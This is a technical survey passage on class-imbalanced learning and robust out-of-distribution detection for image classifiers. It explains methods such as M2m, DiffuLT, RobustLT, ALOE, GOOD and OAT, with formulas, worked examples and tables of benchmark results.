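People who build classifiers can also be short of images of a target class. In a dataset with class imbalance, some classes have far more images than others, and a classifier trained on it tends to recognise the rare classes poorly. *A Systematic Review on Long-Tailed Learning* (Zhang, Almpanidis et al., 2024) describes long-tailed data as an imbalanced dataset with many rare classes that together matter a great deal.

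Major-to-minor translation (M2m) perturbs images of common classes until a classifier assigns them to a rare class, then trains on them with the rare label. The starting images come from the same dataset, so they already have the right size and style and only their class has to change. This is a smaller change than a painting or a handwritten digit would need.

### Why copying a few rare images leads to overfitting

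Researchers often study the problem with CIFAR-LT-10, made by deleting images from CIFAR-10. In the version used most below, the class sizes fall exponentially from 5,000 airplanes to 50 trucks, for a total of 12,406 images. Training minimizes the average loss over all images, and trucks have only 0.4% of the weight in that average. A classifier that always answered "airplane" would be right on about 40% of the training images, but its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on the ten classes, would be 10%. The test set has the same number of images in each class, so ordinary accuracy on it equals balanced accuracy.

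The simplest remedy is re-sampling, which trains the network on each truck image 100 times as often. But there are still only 50 truck images, so the network can overfit, lowering its loss by memorising them, including backgrounds and other details that have nothing to do with trucks.

SMOTE, a method from 2002, creates new examples by interpolation. It takes a rare example x and one of its nearest neighbours x′ from the same class, and returns

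x + u(x′ − x)

where u is a random number between 0 and 1. Every new example lies on a straight line between two old ones, so SMOTE cannot add anything that the existing examples lack. In CIFAR-LT-100, where the class sizes run from 500 down to 5, the five images of the rarest class have only ten such lines between them. Both remedies made matters worse on that dataset. Ordinary training gave a balanced accuracy of 37.2%, SMOTE 34.0% and re-sampling 31.6%.

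### The objective

Kim, Jeong and Shin (2020), in *M2m*, use two networks with the same architecture. The helper classifier g has already gone through ordinary training on the imbalanced dataset, and its weights stay fixed. The classifier f is the one they want to improve. To turn a seed x₀ from a common class k₀ into an example of a rarer class k, they solve

minimise L(g; x, k) + λ · f_k₀(x), starting from x = x₀

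The left-hand term is g's cross-entropy loss for the rare class, as in an ordinary targeted attack. In the right-hand term, f_k₀(x) is f's logit for the seed's original class, and λ is a weight of 0.01, 0.1 or 0.5. This term favours perturbations that also lower this logit.

Suppose λ is 0.1, g gives an airplane image a 2% probability of being a truck, and f gives it an airplane logit of 10. The objective is 3.91 + 1.00 = 4.91. A perturbation that raises g's truck probability to 95% but leaves f's logit at 10 reduces the objective to 1.05. A perturbation that also lowers the logit to 6 reduces the objective to 0.65, so it is the better solution.

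The objective does not require f to classify the image as a truck, because training f on an image it already confidently classified as a truck would barely change it.

### The algorithm

M2m adds images to each class until it is as large as the biggest one. For each addition to class k, it does the following:

1. Choose a seed class k₀, favouring large classes, and pick a random image from it.
2. Add a little noise, then take ten gradient steps that lower the objective, each with an L2 length of 0.1.
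3. Discard the result if g's loss for class k is still above a threshold γ.
4. Discard it anyway with probability β^(N_k₀ − N_k), where N_k₀ and N_k are the sizes of the two classes.
5. If the image survives, add it with the label k. Otherwise, add a copy of a real image of class k.

The method has no explicit perturbation budget, but ten steps of 0.1 can move an image by an L2 distance of at most 1, measured on normalised pixel values. Kim and colleagues generate the images within each training batch, starting late in training. On CIFAR, f is trained on the original data for 160 epochs (passes through the training set) and on the rebalanced data for the last 40.

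Kim and colleagues tried thresholds (γ) of 0.9 and 0.99, which could be interpreted in two ways. If γ is a limit on cross-entropy, 0.9 accepts any image to which g gives at least a 41% probability of belonging to the rare class. But their results list the version without a threshold as γ = 0, which makes sense only if γ is a minimum confidence. In that case, g had to be at least 90% or 99% confident that an image belonged to the rare class.

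### Rejection and the choice of seed class

Step 4 rejects some images at random because the perturbation may not remove all the features of the original class. If an image still clearly shows features of a dog, labelling it "truck" trains f to classify dogs as trucks. Kim and colleagues reason that g erases a class's features more reliably when it was trained on many examples of that class, so they reject images from small seed classes more often. The formula is based on an earlier heuristic in which each additional image adds less than the one before.

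With β = 0.999, a seed from a class of 5,000 images and a target class of 50, the rejection probability is 0.999⁴⁹⁵⁰, or about 0.7%. If the seed class is no larger than the target class, the exponent is zero and M2m always rejects the image.

The same formula determines the choice of seed class. Kim and colleagues want seeds that are likely to be accepted but also come from varied classes, so they maximise the expected logarithm of the acceptance probability plus the entropy of the choice. The solution is to choose each class in proportion to its acceptance probability, 1 − β^(N_k₀ − N_k). For trucks in CIFAR-LT-10, this gives:

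| Seed class | Images | Rejection probability | Share of seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 5,000 | 0.7% | 22.4% |
| Automobile | 2,997 | 5.2% | 21.4% |
| Cat | 1,077 | 35.8% | 14.5% |
| Dog | 387 | 71.4% | 6.5% |
| Ship | 83 | 96.8% | 0.7% |

Across all nine possible seed classes, this rule would accept about three quarters of the images. It depends only on class size, so it selects airplanes slightly more often than automobiles, although automobiles look more like trucks. The exponent is a difference between two counts, so the right β depends on the size of the dataset. In CIFAR-LT-100, β = 0.999 would reject 61% of the images translated from the largest class to the smallest.

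### Balanced accuracy

Kim and colleagues compared M2m with re-sampling, SMOTE and LDAM, a 2019 loss function that makes the classifier keep rare classes further from the decision boundary. Re-sampling and LDAM's re-weighting also have deferred versions, which start late in training as M2m does. These are the balanced accuracies, with the CIFAR datasets at an imbalance ratio of 100 between the largest and smallest class:

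| Dataset | Ordinary training | Re-sampling | SMOTE | Deferred re-sampling | M2m | LDAM, deferred re-weighting | LDAM with M2m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-LT-10 | 68.7% | 70.4% | 71.5% | 75.2% | 78.3% | 77.1% | 79.1% |
| CIFAR-LT-100 | 37.2% | 31.6% | 34.0% | 41.5% | 42.9% | 42.1% | 43.5% |
| CelebA-5 (hair colour) | 72.7% | 72.5% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 75.6% | 74.4% | 75.9% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 31.5% | 28.4% | 23.7% | 30.7% | 32.4% | 31.6% | 33.3% |
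| ImageNet-LT | 38.6% | – | – | 40.8% | 42.2% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Reuters (news text) | 59.8% | 63.3% | 62.5% | 62.4% | 66.3% | 64.1% | 70.0% |

M2m beat the alternatives with either loss function, except on ImageNet-LT, where it did so only with LDAM. Deferred re-sampling is the fairest comparison because it shares M2m's schedule. On CIFAR-LT-10, M2m beat plain re-sampling by 7.9 percentage points, of which 4.8 came from delaying the re-sampling and 3.1 from the perturbed images. The perturbed images matter less when the imbalance is mild. At an imbalance ratio of 10, M2m reached 87.9% and deferred re-sampling 87.1%.

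### Seeds, perturbations and the regularising term

Kim and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time on CIFAR-LT-10:

| Version | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 78.3% |
| Only 500 possible seeds per class | 77.4% |
| Only 10 possible seeds per class | 74.9% |
| No perturbation (unmodified seeds with rare labels) | 73.5% |
| No regularising term (λ = 0) | 76.9% |
| No random rejection | 77.4% |
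| No threshold | 76.9% |
| f in place of the helper g | 75.9% |

Deferred re-sampling alone gives 75.2%, so M2m with ten seeds per class is no better than duplicating real images. The method needs many different seeds.

Without the perturbation, M2m was less accurate than deferred re-sampling, mainly on the common classes. Accuracy on airplanes and automobiles fell from 93.3% to 78.4%, while accuracy on the other eight classes fell from 74.6% to 72.7%. Training on unmodified airplanes labelled "truck" had taught the network that airplanes are sometimes trucks. The perturbation prevents much of this by giving the network something other than the airplane to associate with the label.

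Removing the regularising term lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. Almost all of the loss was in the eight smaller classes. Accuracy on the two largest hardly changed, even though more of their features would remain in images with rare labels. Some of the eight smaller classes also supply seeds, so leftover features may have blurred the boundaries between them.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether each image's label has to match the class its perturbation targets. They used a version of M2m that runs from the start of training, which reached 74.1% accuracy, compared with 70.4% for ordinary re-sampling. When they gave each translated image a random label other than its original or target class, accuracy fell to 71.6%. About two thirds of the gain therefore depended on that match.

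### Why training improves although the image still looks like its seed

Kim and colleagues point out that if g were a perfect classifier, minimising the objective would turn the airplane into a truck, which would amount to collecting more pictures of trucks. With real networks, the result usually looks the same as the seed, so a person would still call it an airplane even though g classifies it as a truck.

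Such an image can help because the perturbation contains patterns that g associates with trucks. The mislabelled-data experiment of Ilyas and colleagues showed that a network can learn to recognise real images from such patterns alone. The seeds also add variety. The 50 real trucks appear in front of a few dozen backgrounds, which a network can memorise. When thousands of different pictures are labelled "truck", no particular background predicts the label, but the patterns from g still do.

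However, g learned about trucks from the same 50 photographs, so the translated images cannot contain new information about what trucks look like. M2m probably helps by making f less dependent on the accidental details of those photographs. Using two helper networks instead of one raised accuracy only to 78.5%, so a better helper adds little.

### Tables with few columns

Gradstein, Salhov and colleagues (2022) report in *Imbalanced Classification via a Tabular Translation GAN* that this kind of translation did not generate informative rare examples for tabular data (rows of measurements about, say, patients or bank transactions) or for simple two-dimensional test data. Replacing M2m's constant step size with an adaptive one did not help much. They show the failure in an example plot but give no accuracy figures for M2m, so it is hard to tell how badly it did.

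They suspect the cause is the small number of columns and the mix of data types in them. In the linear example at the start, 3,072 aligned changes of 8/255 moved the logit by 1.93. With eight columns and the same weights, such changes would move it by only 0.005. The optimisation therefore has to change each value a great deal, and following a classifier's gradient that far can easily produce combinations that no real example has.

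M2m's own results on text fit this explanation. M2m beat deferred re-sampling by 3.9 points on Reuters, where each news story is a list of 1,000 word counts, but by only 0.4 points on a Twitter dataset that represents each word by 50 numbers.

Gradstein and colleagues instead trained a generator to turn common rows into rare ones, alongside a second network that tries to tell the results from real rare rows. A penalty on the distance between input and output keeps the new rows close to the class boundary. They measured average precision, which is higher when the classifier ranks rare examples above common ones. Across 15 small datasets, the mean was 0.487 with the generator, 0.474 with a variant of SMOTE that concentrates on the boundary, and 0.448 with duplicating rare rows. On a table of 203,000 rows, the generator scored 0.444, almost the same as the 0.443 from simply giving rare rows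 more weight.

Cha and Kim (2025), in *Learning Majority-to-Minority Transformations with MMD and Triplet Loss for Imbalanced Classification*, criticise M2m for relying on a pretrained classifier. Their network learns to transform common rows so that they match the distribution of real rare rows directly. It mainly minimises the squared maximum mean discrepancy,

E[s(x, x′)] + E[s(z, z′)] − 2E[s(x, z)]

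where x and x′ are transformed rows, z and z′ are real rare rows, and s is a similarity that equals 1 for identical rows and falls towards 0 as they move apart. For a suitable s, the sum is zero only if the two distributions are the same. A smaller term pulls the new rows towards rare examples near the class boundary.

Unlike M2m's objective, this one rewards movement toward the target distribution itself, though it can only estimate that distribution from the available examples. Several of the 29 datasets tested had fewer than 20 rows from the rare class. Among ten approaches, which did not include M2m, the method had the best average rank for AUROC, at 2.9, but plain duplication came second at 3.7, ahead of SMOTE and three generative models.

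### Later methods for images

On images, newer methods have overtaken M2m. Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffuLT*, trained an image generator on the imbalanced dataset alone and used it to fill up the rare classes. Their comparison includes M2m's best results, which used LDAM. These are the accuracies at an imbalance ratio of 100:

| Method | CIFAR-LT-10 | CIFAR-LT-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70.4% | 38.3% |
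| M2m with LDAM (2020) | 79.1% | 43.5% |
| MisLAS (2021) | 82.1% | 47.0% |
| CMO (2022) | – | 47.2% |
| H2T (2023) | – | 48.9% |
| DiffuLT (2024 preprint) | 84.3% | 50.7% |

The final version of DiffuLT reached 84.7% and 51.5%. CMO's approach is the closest to M2m's. It pastes real rare-class images onto common-class backgrounds, according to the review by Zhang and colleagues. Like M2m, it therefore takes its variety from the common classes, but the rare object is visible in the result.

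DiffuLT also uses common-class images to train its generator. When Shao and colleagues trained the generator only on the rarer classes of CIFAR-LT-100, its images raised accuracy on those classes from 25.0% to 26.0%. When they trained it on all the common-class images as well, accuracy rose to 32.8%, although the generator still produced only rare-class images.

They also sorted the generated images by their distance from the centre of the real class in a classifier's feature space. The cutoff, d, was the largest distance between any two real images of the class. Adding only the images within d of the centre raised overall accuracy from 38.3% to 44.2%. Images between d and 2d away, which tend to blend several classes, raised it to 45.2% with about half as many. Images more than 2d away lowered it to 36.2%. So the most useful training images were slightly outside the target distribution, as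 far as this classifier could measure.

The drawback is the extra computation. DiffuLT typically takes four times as long as ordinary training, while M2m needs one extra classifier and ten gradient steps per translated image near the end of training. Generators can also overfit. *Contrastive Conditional-Unconditional Alignment for Long-tailed Diffusion Model* (2025) shows that a standard diffusion model trained on long-tailed data produces nearly identical images of rare classes, clustered around the training examples.

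### Using perturbation size to rebalance adversarial training

Perturbations can also address class imbalance without translating images between classes. Adversarial training on long-tailed data leaves rare classes especially vulnerable to attack, because common classes dominate both the training and the perturbations. *Taming the Long Tail* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with RobustLT, which perturbs each image away from its own class and keeps its label, but allows larger perturbations for rare classes. Training on larger perturbations pushes the decision boundary further from a class, which counteracts the tendency of common classes to expand into the space around rare ones.

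The budget for class y is

ε_y = (1 − α)ε + αε · √(log K_y) / A

where K_y is the size of the largest class divided by the size of class y, A is the average of √(log K) over all training images, and α sets how unequal the budgets are. The square root comes from an analysis of a linear classifier for two Gaussian classes. For the CIFAR-LT-10 class sizes above, with ε = 8/255 and α = 0.5, airplanes get a budget of 4/255 and trucks one of about 17.7/255, while the average over all images stays at 8/255. RobustLT also raises the budgets gradually from zero at the start of training.

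Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy under a PGD attack on the 80% of classes with the fewest images in a milder CIFAR-LT-100, with an imbalance ratio of 10. RobustLT raised this accuracy from 13.3% to 16.3% with standard adversarial training, and from 18.8% to 23.3% with a method that already corrects for class frequency.

Zhao, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing for Long-Tailed Adversarial Training*, keep RobustLT's budgets but also track which classes the errors go to. Their method, CGRm, regularly attacks the network during training and finds pairs such as trucks that the network mistakes for automobiles. It then penalises the network unless the correct class's logit exceeds the other one by a margin. It concentrates on pairs that are frequent, involve a common class as the wrong answer, and are close together in feature space. These are their results on CIFAR-LT-10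 with a ResNet:

| Training method | Clean images, all classes | Clean images, rare classes | Under attack, all classes | Under attack, rare classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 56.3% | 46.3% | 26.3% | 13.2% |
| With RobustLT | 56.7% | 46.8% | 30.9% | 18.6% |
| With DAFA | 64.1% | 56.9% | 30.5% | 21.3% |
| Frequency correction (BSL) | 70.0% | 64.4% | 32.0% | 22.8% |
| RoBal | 72.4% | 68.1% | 33.5% | 26.7% |
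| With CGRm | 71.8% | 68.2% | 35.3% | 27.9% |

DAFA sets each class's loss weight and perturbation budget by its similarity to other classes, and RoBal combines adversarial training with its own correction for class imbalance. Changing the budgets alone helped under attack but did almost nothing for clean images of rare classes. BSL, which only adjusts the logits for class frequency, did better than RobustLT in every column. CGRm includes a similar correction, which probably explains much of its advantage over RobustLT. It beat RoBal by only one or two points under attack. Neither study's comparisons include M2m, which aims to improve accuracy on unmodified images rather than resistance to attacks.

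## Training on perturbed out-of-domain images to make models more robust

M2m labels a perturbed image with the class that the perturbation targets. Other training methods perturb an out-of-domain image until a classifier becomes confident about it, but then train the classifier to give every class equal probability on that image. Some researchers do this to keep confidence low on unfamiliar images, so that a detector can reject them. Others do it to make the classifier better at recognising its own classes.

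### The uniform label and one training step

Both uses build on outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced in 2018. It adds unmodified out-of-domain images to the training data and gives each one a uniform label, which assigns probability 1/K to each of the K classes. The cross-entropy for this label is

L_U(x) = −(1/K) · (log p₁ + … + log p_K)

and it reaches its minimum, log K, when all the probabilities are equal.

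Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, added perturbations to both kinds of training image. Their method, ALOE, solves a min-max problem:

minimise E_in[max over δ of L(x + δ, y)] + λ · E_out[max over δ of L_U(x + δ)]

The minimisation is over the network's weights, and each maximisation is over perturbations within an L∞ budget. E_in is the average over labelled training images, E_out is the average over out-of-domain images, and λ is 0.5. For CIFAR-10, one training step works as follows:

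1. Draw 64 labelled images and 128 out-of-domain images.
2. Run PGD on each labelled image to raise the loss for its correct class.
3. Run PGD on each out-of-domain image to raise L_U, which pushes the output away from equal probabilities and toward whichever class is easiest to reach.
4. Keep the perturbed images fixed, compute the objective, and update the weights once to lower it.

Suppose an out-of-domain image shows a guitar, and the classifier assigns "truck" a probability of 0.37 and each of the other nine classes 0.07. L_U is 2.49, close to its minimum of 2.30. PGD then raises "truck" to 0.91 and lowers the others to 0.01 each, so L_U rises to 4.15. The derivative of L_U with respect to a logit is pₖ − 1/K, which is 0.81 for "truck" and −0.09 for every other class. The weight update therefore lowers the truck logit and raises the rest. On the unmodified image, the derivatives would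 be 0.27 and −0.03, so the perturbation triples them.

In the mislabelled-data experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, a network learned to recognise trucks from perturbations like this one because the perturbed images were labelled as trucks. Training on such images with a uniform label, which gives every class equal probability, teaches the network not to treat these patterns as evidence for any class.

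### Detection under attack

Chen and colleagues took their out-of-domain training images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of pictures from the web, after removing every image that also appears in CIFAR. They tested on six other datasets, including house numbers, textures and scenes. Their attack perturbed both sides of the comparison. It made out-of-domain images look familiar and in-domain images look unfamiliar, using ten steps and a budget of 1/255. These are the AUROC figures, with maximum confidence as the familiarity score except in the last row:

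| Training method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6% | 10.3% | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| Outlier exposure | 98.5% | 25.1% | 87.7% | 2.9% |
| Adversarial training, in-domain images only | 87.2% | 66.7% | 71.8% | 41.3% |
| Same, plus unmodified outliers | 97.8% | 78.4% | 84.6% | 53.8% |
| ALOE (perturbed outliers) | 98.3% | 91.3% | 83.7% | 61.2% |
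| ALOE with ODIN | 98.6% | 92.7% | 85.8% | 66.6% |

Outlier exposure alone was the best or nearly the best method on clean images but gave almost no protection under attack. Perturbing the outliers instead of using them unmodified added 13 points on CIFAR-10 and 7 on CIFAR-100, so the perturbations help beyond what the images contribute.

AUROC overstates how well the method would work in use. At the threshold that accepts 95% of in-domain images, ALOE with ODIN missed 41.6% of the attacked out-of-domain images on CIFAR-10 and 88.5% on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, AUROC fell from 85.9% at a perturbation budget of 2/255 to 78.8% at 4/255, where the miss rate was 78.5%. Each figure comes from a single training run.

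Ordinary accuracy fell slightly on CIFAR-10, from 94.1% to 93.9%, and more on CIFAR-100, from 75.3% to 71.6%.

### Guaranteeing low confidence throughout a neighbourhood

PGD finds some bad perturbations but cannot show that no worse ones exist. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, instead trained networks whose maximum confidence they could compute a limit for. Their method, GOOD, uses interval bound propagation, which replaces each pixel value with the range it could take within the budget and carries these ranges through the network. If a neuron's inputs lie between l and u, its output before the activation function lies between

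max(w, 0) · l + min(w, 0) · u + b  and  max(w, 0) · u + min(w, 0) · l + b

where w is the neuron's weights and b is a constant. Positive weights carry an upper limit to an upper limit, and negative weights swap the two.

If a network's input is two pixels, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.4, and a perturbation can change each by up to 0.1, then x₁ ranges from 0.4 to 0.6 and x₂ from 0.3 to 0.5. One neuron computes 2x₁ − x₂, which lies between 0.3 and 0.9, and another computes x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, which lies between 0.2 and 0.6. If these are the logits of two classes, the first can exceed the second by at most 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, and the second can exceed the first by at most 0.3. No allowed perturbation can therefore raise the confidence above 1 / (1 + exp(−0.7)), or 67%. The confidence is 55% on the unmodified image and can actually reach only 62%. The 67% limit is higher because it treats the two neurons as independent,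 although no single image makes the first as large as possible and the second as small as possible.

With ten classes, the method bounds the difference between every pair of logits. GOOD then trains the network to shrink the largest of these bounds, D, on out-of-domain images by minimising

log(D²/2 + 1)

The logarithm is needed because D can be enormous early in training. For in-domain images, GOOD uses the ordinary loss without perturbations.

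Some training images from 80 Million Tiny Images show CIFAR-10 classes. Forcing low confidence around those images also lowers confidence on real CIFAR-10 images. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore tried applying the worst-case loss only to the easiest part of each batch, such as 80%, and training on the remaining outliers without perturbations. The table shows results for a CIFAR-10 classifier, with CIFAR-100 as the unseen out-of-domain source and a perturbation budget of 0.01, or about 2.6/255. The guaranteed AUROC uses the computed upper limit on each out-of-domain image's confidence, so no attack on those images within the budget can push the AUROC lower. ACET is an earlier method that trains on perturbed outliers without guarantees.

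| Training method | Accuracy | AUROC, clean | AUROC, attacked | AUROC, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.1% | 84.3% | 13.0% | 0% |
| Outlier exposure | 90.7% | 92.4% | 11.0% | 0% |
| ACET | 89.3% | 90.7% | 74.5% | 0% |
| GOOD, 80% of outliers | 90.1% | 85.6% | 48.2% | 42.3% |
| GOOD, all outliers | 90.1% | 70.0% | 54.7% | 54.2% |

The guarantee barely reduced classification accuracy. An earlier classifier that used interval bounds to certify its labels on CIFAR-10 was only 71.2% accurate at a perturbation budget of 2/255. GOOD has an easier task because it certifies nothing about in-domain images, which an attacker can still perturb to cause a wrong label or a false rejection.

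The guarantee reduced detection performance on clean images, and it holds only for a small budget. ACET did much better under the attacks that Bitterwolf and colleagues tried. They warn that figures from such attacks may be too high, because a network's output can be constant around an out-of-domain image, which leaves PGD no gradient to follow even where a successful perturbation exists.

Easier datasets gave much stronger guarantees. For a classifier of house numbers with a perturbation budget of 0.03, the guaranteed AUROC was at least 97.3% on all four unseen sources in the main comparison. For handwritten digits, results depended on how much the unseen images looked like digits. A GOOD classifier not trained on letters averaged 27.1% confidence on them, compared with 75.0% for ACET and 91.5% for ordinary training, but its guaranteed AUROC for letters was 3.3% at a budget of 0.3.

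### Adding a background class

A classifier can also learn to reject outsiders if it has an extra output for them. Sehwag and colleagues added a "background" class to the adversarial training of a CIFAR-10 classifier and filled it with 5,000 images from one out-of-domain source, the same number as in each real class. They then measured how often perturbed images from each source both avoided the background class and reached a random target class. These are the success rates at the training budget of 8/255:

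| Source of background images | MNIST seeds | ImageNet seeds | VOC12 seeds | Internet photographs | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1% | 44.9% | 54.9% | 46.3% | 88.6% |
| MNIST | 0% | 42.9% | 51.2% | 45.4% | 72.2% |
| ImageNet | 5.5% | 7.4% | 36.3% | 34.7% | 0% |
| VOC12 | 5.1% | 15.8% | 32.2% | 33.1% | 24.0% |
| Internet photographs | 6.6% | 39.1% | 54.5% | 0.9% | 42.3% |
| All four, one class each | 0% | 8.6% | 31.6% | 1.3% | 0% |

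Training on five thousand perturbed images was enough to stop most attacks that started from ImageNet images, and it gave some protection against attacks from sources the classifier had not trained on. Training on digits gave almost no protection against attacks that started from photographs. Training on the internet photographs gave excellent protection against other images from the same source but hardly any against VOC12. Clean accuracy fell by at most 1 percentage point after training on one source and 3.1 points after training on all four.

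Doubling the attack's budget to 16/255 undid much of this. With ImageNet as the background source, the attack success rate rose to 39.1% for ImageNet seeds and 84.8% for VOC12 seeds. With VOC12 as the source, attacks from noise succeeded every time.

### Using outsiders to improve the original classes

In *Removing Undesirable Feature Contributions Using Out-of-Distribution Data*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2021) use such data to improve a classifier rather than to build a detector. They argue that image datasets share undesirable features even when their subjects have nothing in common. These are non-robust features in adversarial training and, in ordinary training, patterns that a network learns because it has too few examples or is biased towards local detail. Among their evidence, they cite the perturbation generators of Naseer and colleagues, which worked across domains.

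Out-of-domain images can teach a network to ignore non-robust features that they share with in-domain images. Lee and colleagues show this with a two-class linear model. An out-of-domain image has one robust feature with an average of 0, because it belongs to neither class, and many non-robust features z_k with an average of ηq. Here q is +1 or −1, depending on which class the non-robust features happen to match, and η measures how strongly they match it. The classifier initially relies only on the non-robust features.

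With a target probability of ½, the gradient of the loss for weight w_k is

z_k · (σ(w·z) − ½)

where σ(w·z) is the probability of class +1. The adversary moves each non-robust feature further in the direction of q by some amount s, so its average becomes (η + s)q. The classifier is then nearly certain of the class q, which makes the bracket about q/2. The product is (η + s)q²/2 = (η + s)/2, which is positive whatever q is. Each update therefore reduces the weights of the non-robust features. The robust feature averages zero, so its weight does not change.

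With η = 1 and s = 0.2, the gradient for every non-robust weight is 0.6, of which 0.5 would remain without any perturbation, so most of the benefit in this model comes from the out-of-domain images themselves. Once the classifier has learned to use the robust feature, the adversary moves that feature too, and its weight also shrinks, though with a gradient of only 0.1. Training on labelled in-domain images has to make up for this loss.

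Lee and colleagues call their method out-of-distribution data augmented training, or OAT. Its adversarial version has the same objective as ALOE, and a standard version leaves out both perturbations. The table compares the adversarial version with ordinary adversarial training at a perturbation budget of 8/255. AutoAttack combines four attacks. The ImageNet rows use ten classes at 64 by 64 pixels, with the other 990 classes as out-of-domain data.

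| Dataset and training | Clean | PGD | Carlini and Wagner | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 87.5% | 49.9% | 50.8% | 48.3% |
| CIFAR-10, with OAT | 86.6% | 56.8% | 52.4% | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial | 61.4% | 24.7% | 24.7% | 22.8% |
| CIFAR-100, with OAT | 61.5% | 30.0% | 27.9% | 25.4% |
| ImageNet, adversarial | 82.8% | 48.8% | 48.9% | 48.3% |
| ImageNet, with OAT | 81.9% | 59.0% | 54.7% | 53.8% |

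On CIFAR-10, the gain was 7 points against PGD but less than 2 against AutoAttack. Lee and colleagues suggest that out-of-domain images contain few of the non-robust features that the Carlini and Wagner attack exploits. They also found that giving the out-of-domain images more weight raised accuracy under PGD but lowered it under the Carlini and Wagner attack. Part of the improvement against PGD may therefore be specific to that attack. The ImageNet gain of 5.5 points against AutoAttack is more convincing.

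### Which outside images help

Images with no obvious connection to the task improved robustness. On CIFAR-10, adding images of house numbers, Simpsons characters or fashion products raised accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 50.4% to between 53.3% and 53.9%. On the ten ImageNet classes, Places365 scenes raised it from 49.0% to 59.9%, and VisDA-17 images, which have no background, raised it to 55.3%. Lee and colleagues infer that non-robust features come from visual complexity and that plain images therefore contain fewer of them.

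The standard version helped most when labelled images were scarce. These are the accuracies on clean images after training on 2,500 labelled images or on the full training set:

| Out-of-domain images | CIFAR-10, 2,500 | CIFAR-10, full | CIFAR-100, 2,500 | CIFAR-100, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4% | 94.5% | 24.4% | 74.9% |
| House numbers | 68.6% | 94.5% | 24.8% | 75.7% |
| Simpsons characters | 70.1% | 94.4% | 27.0% | 76.0% |
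| 80 Million Tiny Images | 72.5% | 95.2% | 26.1% | 76.3% |

Poorly chosen out-of-domain images can lower accuracy. With only 100 labelled ImageNet images at 64 by 64 pixels, using VisDA-17 as the out-of-domain dataset lowered accuracy from 37.9% to 36.2%, while using Places365 raised it to 41.8%. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to predict whether a pair of datasets will work before trying it.

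### Rejecting outsiders and classifying insiders

Because ALOE and adversarial OAT have the same objective, one experiment can measure both detection and robust classification. Chen and colleagues also measured accuracy on attacked in-domain CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 1/255. Adversarial training alone reached 84.8%, adding unmodified outliers lowered this to 78.6%, and perturbing the outliers brought it back to 84.0%. The same changes raised detection AUROC from 66.7% to 91.3%. On CIFAR-100, ALOE classified attacked images 1.4 points more accurately than adversarial training. The perturbed outliers therefore helped rejection far more than classification in these tests, although the small budget left less room for improvement than in the tests by Lee and colleagues.

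Classification and detection also benefit from different out-of-domain images. To improve classification, the images need to share misleading patterns with the training data, as Simpsons characters apparently do. For detection, *RODEO* (2025) proposes generating outliers that are diverse and close to the training distribution but still conceptually distinct from it. The digits in the trial by Sehwag and colleagues illustrate the risk of using outliers that are neither diverse nor close.

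Training a classifier to reject outliers can also make it worse at recognising its own classes when their appearance changes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) compares two ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, one with unperturbed outlier exposure. Outlier exposure improved detection on most benchmarks with unseen classes, but the network generalised less well to known classes under a covariate shift. This is plausible because a sketch of a truck differs from the training images in some of the same ways as a picture of an unseen class, and training on outliers with a uniform label teaches the network to be unsure about both.

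### Newer methods and stronger attacks

Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025) argue in *HALO* that training must include attacks in both directions, since methods such as ACET perturb only the outliers and remain vulnerable to attacks that make in-domain images look unfamiliar. They adapt TRADES, a form of adversarial training with separate loss terms for accuracy on clean images and for changes in the output under perturbation. HALO also trains on helper images, which are twice as far from the original as the attacked image is and have the label an ordinary classifier gives the attacked image. This discourages the network from holding its output constant well beyond the maximum perturbation size allowed in the attack, which would reduce accuracy on clean images.

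HALO's average AUROC on a standard benchmark was higher than the next best method's by 3.2 points on clean images, 6.8 when the attack perturbed outliers, 9.0 when it perturbed in-domain images and 5.4 when it perturbed both. Lyons Keenan and colleagues report that the improvement also held against attacks transferred from other models and attackers of different strengths.

All these methods require a new training run, which Stoica and colleagues consider a major drawback. Their smoothing method, ROSS, works on an existing network. Under attack, it beat earlier detectors by up to 40 AUROC points. They report strong results both when the attack made outliers look in-domain and when it made in-domain images look like outliers.

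*Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Chang and Chen, 2025) introduces SaGD, a method that trains without out-of-domain images and perturbs only in-domain ones. It arranges the network's features in two curved spaces, one spherical and one hyperbolic, and measures how unfamiliar an image is by its distance to its k-th nearest neighbour in the training set. Adversarial training tends to produce networks whose loss rises steeply if the weights change slightly. To counter this, each "sharpness-aware" update first moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss, then uses the gradient from that point.

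They compared SaGD with two methods that train on outliers. ATOM adds a rejection class and selects outliers near the detection boundary, and ATD trains a separate network to tell the features of in-domain images from those of outliers. The averages below cover clean images and five attacks at 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 network:

| Method | AUROC, clean | AUROC, average | Miss rate, average | AUROC, AutoAttack |
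|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOM | 88.2% | 79.1% | 56.1% | – |
| ATD | 94.2% | 87.4% | 42.6% | 83.9% |
| SaGD | 95.8% | 94.8% | 27.7% | 93.0% |

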